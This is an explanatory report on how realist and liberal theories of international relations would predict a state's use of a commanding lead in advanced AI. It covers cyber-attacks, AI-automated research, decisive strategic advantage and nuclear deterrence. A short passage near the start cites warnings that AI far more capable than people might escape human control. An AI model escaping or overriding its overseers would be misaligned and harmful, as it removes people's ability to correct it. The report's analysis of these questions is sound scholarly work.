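# How a Dominant Power Would Use Advanced AI: Realist and Liberal Theories of International Relations

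## The question and the ideas it rests on

International relations theory is the branch of political science that tries to explain why states fight, ally, trade, and keep or break agreements. Scholars have long asked whether a state far more powerful than all the others would exploit them or hold itself back. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, raises this question again because it could give one state such a lead.

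Suppose one state has AI that can break into any rival's computer networks, including the ones that run its power grid, banks and air defences. The same AI speeds up all of that state's weapons research. The nearest rivals are two years behind.

The leading government could attack a rival, for instance by shutting down its command systems or hunting for the submarines and mobile launchers that carry its nuclear weapons. It could instead threaten such attacks to extract concessions, such as better trade terms, a disputed border or the end of the rival's own AI programme. It could ration access by selling the AI to friendly governments on conditions and refusing it to the rest. It could share the benefits, for instance by giving away new medicines or repairing the security holes it finds in other countries' networks. Or it could accept limits on itself, such as rules, inspections or a vote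 for other states over some uses of the AI. Real policy would probably mix these. Allies would also have reason to worry, since their networks would be as vulnerable as anyone else's.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine the United States in roughly this position, able to design new weapons, launch devastating cyber-attacks and run influence operations abroad. They use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the leader undermines another country's survival. A government could take a great deal from other countries without trampling any of them, so the options between conquest and generosity need as much attention as conquest.

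The imagined case makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a state holds the AI, whereas in the United States companies build it. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what companies make, it may draw closer to them, and rivals may not believe the two are separate. They cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. That research found that Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The second assumption is that people stay in control of the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that AI far more capable than people might escape their control. Theories about what governments want would then explain rather little.

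### How close present AI comes to the case

Part of this scenario is already real. The clearest public evidence on hacking is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models took over its research section without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that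 the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. AI is also doing a growing share of AI research, where any lead would compound. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully alone in any area.

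The two-year gap is further from present conditions. AISI found that two recent Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, some of which are now doing AI research. METR, an independent safety research organisation, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Outsiders can check this only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

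If one country's developers kept up 1.9 times the old pace of progress while everyone else stayed at the old pace, a six-month lead would grow within a year to about 17 months of progress, measured at the old pace. This illustrates how a two-year gap could open, but it isn't a forecast, because rivals would probably speed up too, using their own AI or stolen copies of the leader's. A two-year gap also wouldn't automatically bring a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes against all opposition and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible.

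### Anarchy, great powers, unipolarity and hegemony

Political scientists call the setting in which states act *anarchy*, meaning that no authority above states can enforce the agreements between them. The term does not imply disorder, since on most days planes cross borders, post arrives and governments pay their debts. But when the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, ordered Russia in March 2022 to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, Russia carried on, and the court had no police to enforce the order. A large enough lead in AI might end anarchy in this sense. Rendall and colleagues describe a move "from anarchy to hierarchy", in which the leading state would itself become the authority that others cannot defy.

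A *great power* is a state with enough military and economic strength that even the strongest state cannot ignore it or expect to defeat it without heavy losses. The Soviet Union was one. Its economy was much smaller than the American one, but every American president of the Cold War had to plan around its army and nuclear arsenal.

*Unipolarity* is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other but does not rule them. The usual example is the United States after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In the mid-2000s, the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. Yet in March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the United States had to change its plans.

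A *hegemon* is a state strong enough to set the main rules of international politics and willing to do so. The United States acted as one at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where it largely decided how the post-war monetary system would work, with the dollar at its centre. A state can be strong enough without being willing. The United States already had the world's largest economy after the First World War, but its Senate kept it out of the League of Nations, which was meant to keep the peace.

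The state in the opening case leads a unipolar world and is far more powerful than any other state. Realists and liberals disagree about whether it would go on to act as a hegemon, as something much harsher, or as neither.

### Realism and liberalism

Realism is a family of theories that explains state conduct mainly by power, security and the lack of a world government. Classical realists trace conflict to human nature, while structural realists trace it to anarchy, which leaves every state to look after itself. Structural realists also treat each state as a single actor with a single set of interests. Many realists stress relative gains. A deal that makes two states richer can still worry the one that gains less, because the other can turn its extra wealth into weapons. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, an assessment of a book on AI and international relations theory, observes that the competition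 for AI seems to support this. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, thinks that realist ideas apply to AI fairly easily, and names the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to be safe make the other side less safe. For example, a government that builds AI to find the holes in its own networks also learns how to get into everyone else's. Realists expect a state with a commanding lead to act according to its interests and opportunities.

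Liberals in international relations, a label that has little to do with the American left, agree with realists that there is no world government, but they think trade, elected government and shared institutions change what states want and what they can get. They also put more weight on absolute gains, meaning whether each side ends up better off than before. Burton suggests that for AI this could mean common rules, and institutions that make each side's technology more transparent and give governments somewhere to consult. AI might even help such institutions work, since it could help monitor arms control agreements, as Rendall and colleagues note. The liberal theories most relevant to a dominant power concern the liberal international order, the rules, institutions, alliances and open markets that the United States and its partners built after 1945. Supporters of these theories expect a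 leading state to accept limits on its own power because it gets consent and stability in return.

### What theories of this kind can predict

Realist and liberal theories describe how states tend to act under stated conditions, such as when one state is far stronger than the rest and nobody can punish it. Economists make the same kind of claim when they say that a company with no competitors will tend to raise its prices. Nobody expects them to predict the day or the amount, and one monopolist that kept its prices low would not refute the claim. Similarly, realist and liberal theories cannot be used to predict what a particular president will decide in a particular week, and personalities, elections and mistakes can all lead a government to act differently than expected.

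It can also be hard to tell whether the stated conditions hold. In the book that Arsenault reviews, Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala measure an "AI balance of power" using patents, innovation scores and technology exports. Arsenault objects that patents differ enormously in what they are good for and that software, unlike tanks, is invisible. Rendall and colleagues similarly note that states themselves may disagree about who is ahead. If governments cannot agree on which state is strongest, or by how much, a theory about what the strongest state does is of limited use to them.

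The opening case also has no precedent, since no state has ever held a lead of this kind. Patell and Guest point out that how the United States acts now might tell other countries little about what it would do once they constrained it far less. History can show how leading states behaved with smaller advantages, but applying that evidence to a much larger advantage requires an argument that may be wrong.

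Both families of theory can also accommodate evidence that seems to count against them, since a realist can redescribe almost any generous act as disguised self-interest and a liberal can dismiss almost any act of coercion as a lapse. For the evidence to favour one theory over the other, we need a way of sorting it that does not depend on which theory we already prefer.

### Four reasons for leaving a capability unused

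If the leading state could black out a rival's cities, its government might still choose not to for any of four broad reasons.

1. It gains nothing. The rival may buy its exports, or quiet access to the grid's computers may be worth more for spying than a blackout would be.
2. The rival deters it. The rival may answer with nuclear weapons, or cut off some material that the leader's own industry needs.
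3. Rules or institutions bind it. A treaty forbids the attack, a legislature withholds permission, or allies with a say in the decision refuse.
4. It thinks the use wrong. Officials will not cut the power to hospitals, even if the attack would be safe, useful and legal.

These reasons for holding back all look the same from the outside, since the lights stay on in every case, but they don't all support the same theory. Having nothing to gain and fearing retaliation both fit realism, because a purely self-interested state would hold off for either reason. Only rules and moral refusal count against a purely realist account. A binding rule or institution is evidence for liberal theory. A belief that the act is wrong is evidence for the force of norms, the shared standards of proper conduct that a separate school, the constructivists, has studied most closely. Self-restraint here means not using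 an advantage that one could use profitably and safely, so a state that has nothing to gain or fears retaliation is not showing self-restraint.

A rule supports liberal theory when it changes a government's decision in a way that a rival's power alone would not have. Fairly clear examples are a court that stops its own government and an alliance leader that gives up something it wanted because the members voted against it. A treaty that a government keeps only because the other side would retaliate does not qualify, since deterrence explains the compliance.

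One way to tell deterrence from self-restraint is to look at what happened when conditions changed. If the rival lost its ability to retaliate and the leader soon attacked, deterrence had been holding the leader back. If the leader kept to a rule after doing so began to harm its interests, that is better evidence of self-restraint than years of keeping to it with nothing to lose. Records of private discussions also help, particularly where officials considered an attack, agreed that it would work, and gave their reasons for rejecting it. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a government that is afraid to act has a strong incentive to present its caution as principle.

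Not every use of a capability to coerce others supports realism, because governments also attack out of ideology, anger or bad information, sometimes against their own interest. A government may also have several reasons for holding back, such as fear of retaliation, dislike of the idea and a treaty it has signed. Where the record does not show which motive made the difference, the episode should count for neither theory.

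## How much dominance advanced AI could give a state

### A lead, unipolarity and a decisive strategic advantage

Being ahead in AI, being far stronger than every other state, and being unstoppable are different things, though people who write about AI and world power often conflate them. The United States is ahead in AI today, but Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes AI power as bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), with the United States and China dominant. In the 1990s the United States led a unipolar world and still could not get North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme. Only a decisive strategic advantage would remove such resistance.

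Realists and liberals expect different conduct in each situation. A state that merely leads in AI faces rivals that can still hurt it, so realists expect it to be careful with them while it hurries to turn its lead into a more lasting advantage. Liberals expect it to make deals, since both sides still have something to offer. The two schools disagree most about a unipolar world, where the leader still wants bases, markets and help from other states. Realists think weak opposition tempts the leader to take more, while liberals think the leader gets more from willing partners than from resentful ones.

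A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not need partners, so the main reason liberals give for a strong state to accept limits would not apply. It would also have no other state to fear, and many realist explanations assume that states fear each other. Its conduct would probably depend mostly on its own laws, politics and beliefs, which structural realists leave out of their theory.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom separates having such an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale prefers to count only advantages the holder might plausibly use, because a germ that kills 99% of humanity, for example, is of no use to a democracy. Bostrom's definition suits this report better, because we can't ask whether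 a state would hold back if the definition already includes the will to dominate.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

Bostrom drew on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. A decade ago, many people who worried about this imagined a single project going from human-level AI to far beyond it within hours or weeks.

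In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a four-step argument about the United States and China.

1. AI takes over AI research, so progress no longer waits for human researchers.
2. Progress becomes so fast that a lead of months turns into a large gap in ability.
3. The leading country uses the gap to invent weapons and to break into its rivals' computers.
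4. The new weapons and intrusions work even against a rival's nuclear forces.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find much the same chain in statements by AI company leaders and policy writers, and call it the "dominance doctrine". Like the opening case, this doctrine assumes that people stay in control of the AI.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a coalition whose equipment was 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects AI to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same as the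 coalition's lead over Iraq.

By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead is worth only five years. To make it worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 40 times the old pace. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might still be enough in a very rapid takeoff, because the first far-superhuman systems could shut down other armies by hacking alone. The case that a lead of months is enough therefore rests on different and much more demanding assumptions than the case for a lead of years.

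### Whether a lead of months would grow

Of the four steps, the automation of AI research has the best support, since it is already under way at Anthropic. But today's models require long training runs on expensive chips, so Pimpale expects progress to far-superhuman AI to take months or years at the fastest. Several projects could then be making that progress at the same time. Supporters of the dominance argument answer that AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, as Amadori and colleagues report.

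It is less clear that the gap would then keep growing. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. As progress speeds up, the gap between their AIs' abilities widens, but the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader. The leader therefore has a large advantage for six months. To make it last longer, the leader must either slow the follower down or find something the follower can't copy.

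Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, particularly if it took most of the world by surprise. Without very fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues from historical cases that gradual progress could also bring such an advantage.

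Theft could end a leading state's advantage early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), say that AI companies' present security cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model. They add that very advanced AI might be enough to overwhelm a country that has today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Aschenbrenner agrees about the risk of theft and expects China to steal the key methods unless American companies secure them.

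A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would stop once AI did the research, since no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That seems right for gossip and job-hopping but less convincing for hacking, because the models would still be stored on computers, and the defenders would need to be better than attackers who have strong AI of their own.

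### Turning a lead into weapons

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon stresses that having an idea for a weapon is not the same as having the weapon. Even if a country used AI to find a way to make drone swarms highly effective, it would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design questions, and retrain an army whose branches want different things. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

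Cyber capability avoids much of this delay because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon allows that a state able to find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's command networks could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a time. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. The Zero Energy tests make such an advantage easier to imagine but don't settle the question, since nobody was defending the network in those tests.

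In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth, because so much of that cost is office work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. Cheaper hardware matters because it changes the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend $10 for every $1 the attacker spends.

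These figures support a smaller saving than tenfold. If AI made all the research and administration free, 31% to 51% of the companies' costs would remain, so hardware would become two to three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would also require cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, noting that a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But even a tenfold saving would only reduce the cost of the $10 million interceptor to that of the $1 million missile.

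### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence rests on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about this capability in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) and discussed it in detail in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An attacker could try to defeat this capability by destroying every enemy weapon before launch (what strategists call a *splendid first strike*), cutting the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or shooting down whatever they launch.

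Submarines are the hardest target. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that can pick up the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale imagines a dense fleet of satellites finding submarines, some using lasers that can detect a boat down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and drones then following each boat. A state can protect its submarines by jamming the sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keeping its boats near home. Fearon notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could do the same in Lake Superior.

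Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more exposed. AI already sorts through satellite pictures well, and it could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to bomb. But the countermeasures are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, dummy launchers, faster driving and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites themselves.

Breaking into the command network might delay retaliation without preventing it. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. Attackers also can't test their malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war.

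A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, as traffickers do with drugs.

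Lalwani also cites Edward Geist, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, who thinks AI may help the hiding side more than the seeking side. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist expects AI to be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception easier.

### Why 99% may not be enough

If an attacker has the same independent chance *p* of stopping each warhead in an illustrative arsenal of 300, then on average 300 × (1 − *p*) warheads survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*³⁰⁰.

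| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | almost certain |
| 99% | 3 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 3% |

An attacker that destroys 99% of its enemy's warheads should expect to lose about three cities if each surviving warhead hits one. Adding a missile defence that stops 90% of the survivors raises the combined success rate only to 99.9%, which still leaves about a one in four chance of losing a city. To be 99% sure that nothing gets through, the attacker would have to miss no more than about one warhead in 30,000.

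Many real warheads travel together, so their chances of surviving an attack aren't independent. If the 300 were spread evenly across ten submarines, an attacker with a 99% chance of sinking each one would have about a 90% chance of sinking all ten. Otherwise, at least 30 warheads would remain for retaliation. The attacker also wouldn't know that its chance was really 99%. Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To attack, the president would have to risk American cities on a system that nobody had ever tried.

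Some strategists would accept less than complete success. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, even a 90% success rate could make American threats more believable. Most academic specialists disagree because they think a few surviving weapons are enough to make any attack senseless. The disagreement is about how much loss a government would accept and for what, so more data about AI would not resolve it.

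Pimpale's best reply to these countermeasures is that AI could make the attacker's satellites and interceptors cheap while the defender still pays the old price for silos and submarines. The defender would then lose each round of the arms race. This would be a serious problem for a state that responded only with expensive weapons, but it matters less if nets and decoys are enough. The attacker would also have to build several enormous systems, and its rivals would have years to watch the construction.

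Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case when a rival has time to react, because the attacker must succeed almost everywhere at once without a rehearsal, while the defender needs only a few survivors. Their case is weaker against AI far beyond human ability. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks the idea fanciful. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and compare people guessing at such an AI's methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is a fair warning against certainty, but not an estimate of how likely such an AI is.

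Even if nuclear deterrence holds, it protects only some countries. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons, and many of those have no nuclear-armed ally. A state that leads in AI could therefore be close to a decisive strategic advantage over most of the world while falling well short of one over China or Russia.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also become dominant without threatening anyone. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. In recent history, large and small rich economies have grown at roughly similar rates, so their relative sizes have changed slowly. Once AI and robots can do most work, output can pay for more workers, which produce more output, and growth may keep speeding up. Davidson models this with the equation

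Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Start one country at 2 and another at 1. When kt reaches 0.25, their outputs are 4 and 1.33, a ratio of three to one. At 0.4 they are 10 and 1.67, or six to one, and at 0.45 the ratio is eleven to one. The equation soon goes to infinity, so it can describe only a stretch of growth before some physical limit slows it.

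Trade changes the result because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, and the other countries would outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world alone. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

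Davidson's strongest objection to his own argument is that followers can copy the leader. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, for example, and those factories would then build the new robots. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home, at some cost to its own companies. A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the energy and material in the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

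Wealth alone wouldn't overcome nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet have had little success in making it do anything it strongly opposes. A state that economically outgrew the rest of the world would create unprecedented unipolarity, but it would gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it could use its wealth to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

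### Diffusion and the gap between the United States and China

Two books about earlier technologies suggest that being first often matters less than spreading a technology widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve many industries at once. He argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads them through its whole economy, which takes decades and needs large numbers of ordinary engineers. On his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it spread machine-based manufacturing better, even though it did not lead the world in science.

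Michael Horowitz similarly argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a state adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers during the First World War, yet by 1941 the American and Japanese navies used carriers far better. If AI resembles carriers, the country that invents the best models may not gain the most from them. Segal reports that the European Union, India, Japan and other middle powers are counting on a similar outcome.

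AI could spread faster than electricity did, because AI agents may be able to install themselves in a company and train its staff. That would shorten the decades that adoption takes in Ding's account, for followers as well as for the leader.

The United States currently appears to have a large lead over China in hardware but a small one in the performance of released models. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China about 15%. American export controls are meant to protect this advantage of about five to one. In 2024 American developers produced 40 notable models and Chinese developers 15. Those numbers are old for this field. On the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the gap between the two countries' released models was only four to seven months.

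One reason is that companies can copy their rivals' methods. Davidson notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training methods that American companies had developed. China also trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, and Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Hardware could come to matter more if AI does most AI research, because the country with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers.

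### Size, duration and visibility of the lead

How a leading state uses AI should depend first on the size of its lead, measured by what other states can still do in response. A large lead in benchmark scores matters little against a rival whose nuclear-armed submarines remain hidden, because that rival can still retaliate. A much smaller lead could leave a country with weak networks and no nuclear weapons unable to resist. The same government might therefore bargain with some countries and coerce others.

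In Winter-Levy's account, how long a state's AI advantage lasts depends on how fast AI progress turns into usable power and how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, the leader has a window in which to use its advantage. The American navy had a similar advantage at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming first strike. A leader that expects its window to close soon has a reason to act quickly, while one that expects to lead for decades can wait and may care more about its reputation.

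How visible a capability is affects both what the leader can do with it and how rivals respond. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites, but they might miss better software for analysing pictures the leader already collects. A hidden capability is useful in a surprise attack, but a government can't extract concessions with a power that nobody knows it has. Once it reveals the power, its rivals can start work on countermeasures. Rivals may also respond to a capability that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can really do. A state wrongly convinced that its nuclear weapons are about to become useless might attack while it still could.

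## Why realists expect a dominant power to use its advantage

In 416 BC Athens, the leading naval power in Greece, ordered the small neutral island of Melos to join its empire. In the historian Thucydides' account, the Melians appealed to justice, and the Athenians answered that the strong do what they can while the weak suffer what they must. Melos refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed its men and enslaved its women and children. *Realism*, a textbook chapter by Jackson and Sørensen, begins the realist tradition with Thucydides. The British historian E. H. Carr applied the same idea to the age of the League of Nations in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), which attacked the hopeful writers of the time. Dunne and Schmidt (2014) summarise the realist view that those writers ignored power and overestimated how many interests nations share. Carr thought that international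 government amounts to rule by whichever state provides the power behind it.

### Offensive realism

Thucydides and Carr described how strong states behave. The political scientist John Mearsheimer tried to show why even a state with no wish to dominate anyone would behave the same way. He calls his theory *offensive realism* and sets it out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Snyder (2002) summarizes the argument in *Mearsheimer's World* as follows.

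1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can be certain what the others intend.
4. Survival is each great power's main goal.
5. Great powers act rationally.
6. Therefore great powers fear each other, and each tries to gain as much power over the others as it safely can.

Mearsheimer argues that states seek dominance for security, not out of greed or hatred. A neighbour that is friendly today may have a different government in ten years, and nobody can calculate how much power will be enough by then. He concludes that a state is safest when it has no equals. But in his theory, great powers expand only when the gains clearly exceed the risks, and when a rival blocks them they wait for a better moment.

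Mearsheimer uses "hegemon" for the only great power in a region or in the world, whether or not it sets the rules. The United States, in the Western Hemisphere, is the only regional hegemon of modern times by this definition. He considers global hegemony virtually impossible unless a state achieves "clear-cut nuclear superiority", meaning that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation.

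Aschenbrenner expects advanced AI to provide this kind of superiority, while Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that it could. Offensive realism predicts that if a leading state saw a safe way to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless, it would take it, whoever governed the country. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still treats competition between great powers as endemic to the modern system of industrialised states.

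Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in a 2019 chapter, *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. Tinnirello considers the many calls for AI that serves everyone, including Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, alongside the strong likelihood that states will use AI for war. Rendall and colleagues took the idea of a move from anarchy to hierarchy from this chapter. On Mearsheimer's assumptions, Bostrom's principle has little chance, because no government could be certain that the others would honour it, and one that honoured it alone would risk its survival.

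In the opening case, an offensive realist would expect the leader to judge each option by its effect on relative power. Giving away a new cancer drug would reduce its lead only slightly. Repairing the security holes in a rival's networks would give up an advantage, so the leader would keep quiet about the holes it could use. It would sell AI to friendly states in versions that left them dependent on it, and refuse any inspection that slowed its own research more than its rivals'. It would not attack a rival that could still destroy its cities.

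### Defensive realism

Snyder points out that Mearsheimer's conclusion does not follow from the five assumptions alone. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded structural realism, would find little fault with any of them, yet he thought that sensible governments seek only an "appropriate" amount of power. Mearsheimer must also assume that great powers value safety so highly that they never have enough of it. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* similarly distinguishes defensive realists, who think that states struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure, from offensive realists, who think that states continue until they dominate their surroundings.

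Waltz expects a state to stop seeking more power mainly because of *balancing*. When one state grows too strong, others build up their own forces or ally against it, as European states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. A bid for dominance can therefore leave a state with more enemies and less safety. Mearsheimer acknowledges in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz's states want to be somewhat stronger than their rivals, but Waltz never recommends war as a way to achieve this.

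Snyder restates the disagreement in economic terms. Security here means the probability that nobody will attack a state's core interests over some period. In an invented example, a state's present lead might make it 90% safe for the next 20 years, doubling the lead might make it 95% safe, and doubling it again might make it 97% safe. Each doubling adds less safety than the one before. If each also costs more and frightens more neighbours, the state should stop well short of dominance, as Waltz expects. Mearsheimer thinks the costs fall as a state pulls ahead, because weaker opponents can do less to stop it.

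AI could fit either pattern. If AI takes over AI research, the leader may need fewer resources for each further gain in ability, which would support Mearsheimer. But if rivals can protect their missiles with nets and decoys, each gain may also add less to the leader's safety than the last, which would support Waltz.

Some great powers have not behaved as defensive realism predicts. Bids for hegemony have failed repeatedly, so states that wanted only security should have learned not to attempt them. In separate work, Rendall asks why some great powers are still so reckless, citing Napoleonic France, Hitler's Germany and Putin's Russia, and finds the problem above all in authoritarian great powers. If that is right, defensive realism is a better guide to what would be prudent for a leading state than to what that state will do.

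### Jervis's four worlds

The security dilemma can lead states into conflict even when they want only safety. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) identified two variables that determine how severe it is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which roughly means whether the same money buys more ability to take territory or to hold it. The second is whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. For example, a peaceful state can show its intentions by building a fortress, which can't be used to invade. Together these variables produce four possible worlds. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Jervis.

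| | Attack has the edge | Defence has the edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Most dangerous. Each side has a reason to strike first, and neither can show that it is peaceful. *Example: AI that finds software flaws, if attackers exploit them faster than defenders repair them* | Tense but manageable. Arming alarms others, though each side can be safe at a tolerable cost. *Example: the same AI, if defenders repair flaws first* |
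| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can identify themselves, but attack is tempting. *Example: a visible superintelligence project that would bring a decisive advantage* | Safest. *Example: nets and decoys that protect nuclear missiles* |

Cyber capability belongs in the top row because observers cannot tell whether a government intends to use a model to repair networks or to break into them. The column is less certain because it depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. An attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender has to fix them all, but a defender with good AI can search its own software before anyone else sees it. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

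Almost nothing can defend a city against nuclear weapons, so Jervis treated the ability to retaliate as the equivalent of defence. Measures that only help missiles survive therefore belong in the safest world. A missile shield could move states towards the most dangerous world, even though it looks defensive, because it might stop the few warheads an opponent had left after a first strike.

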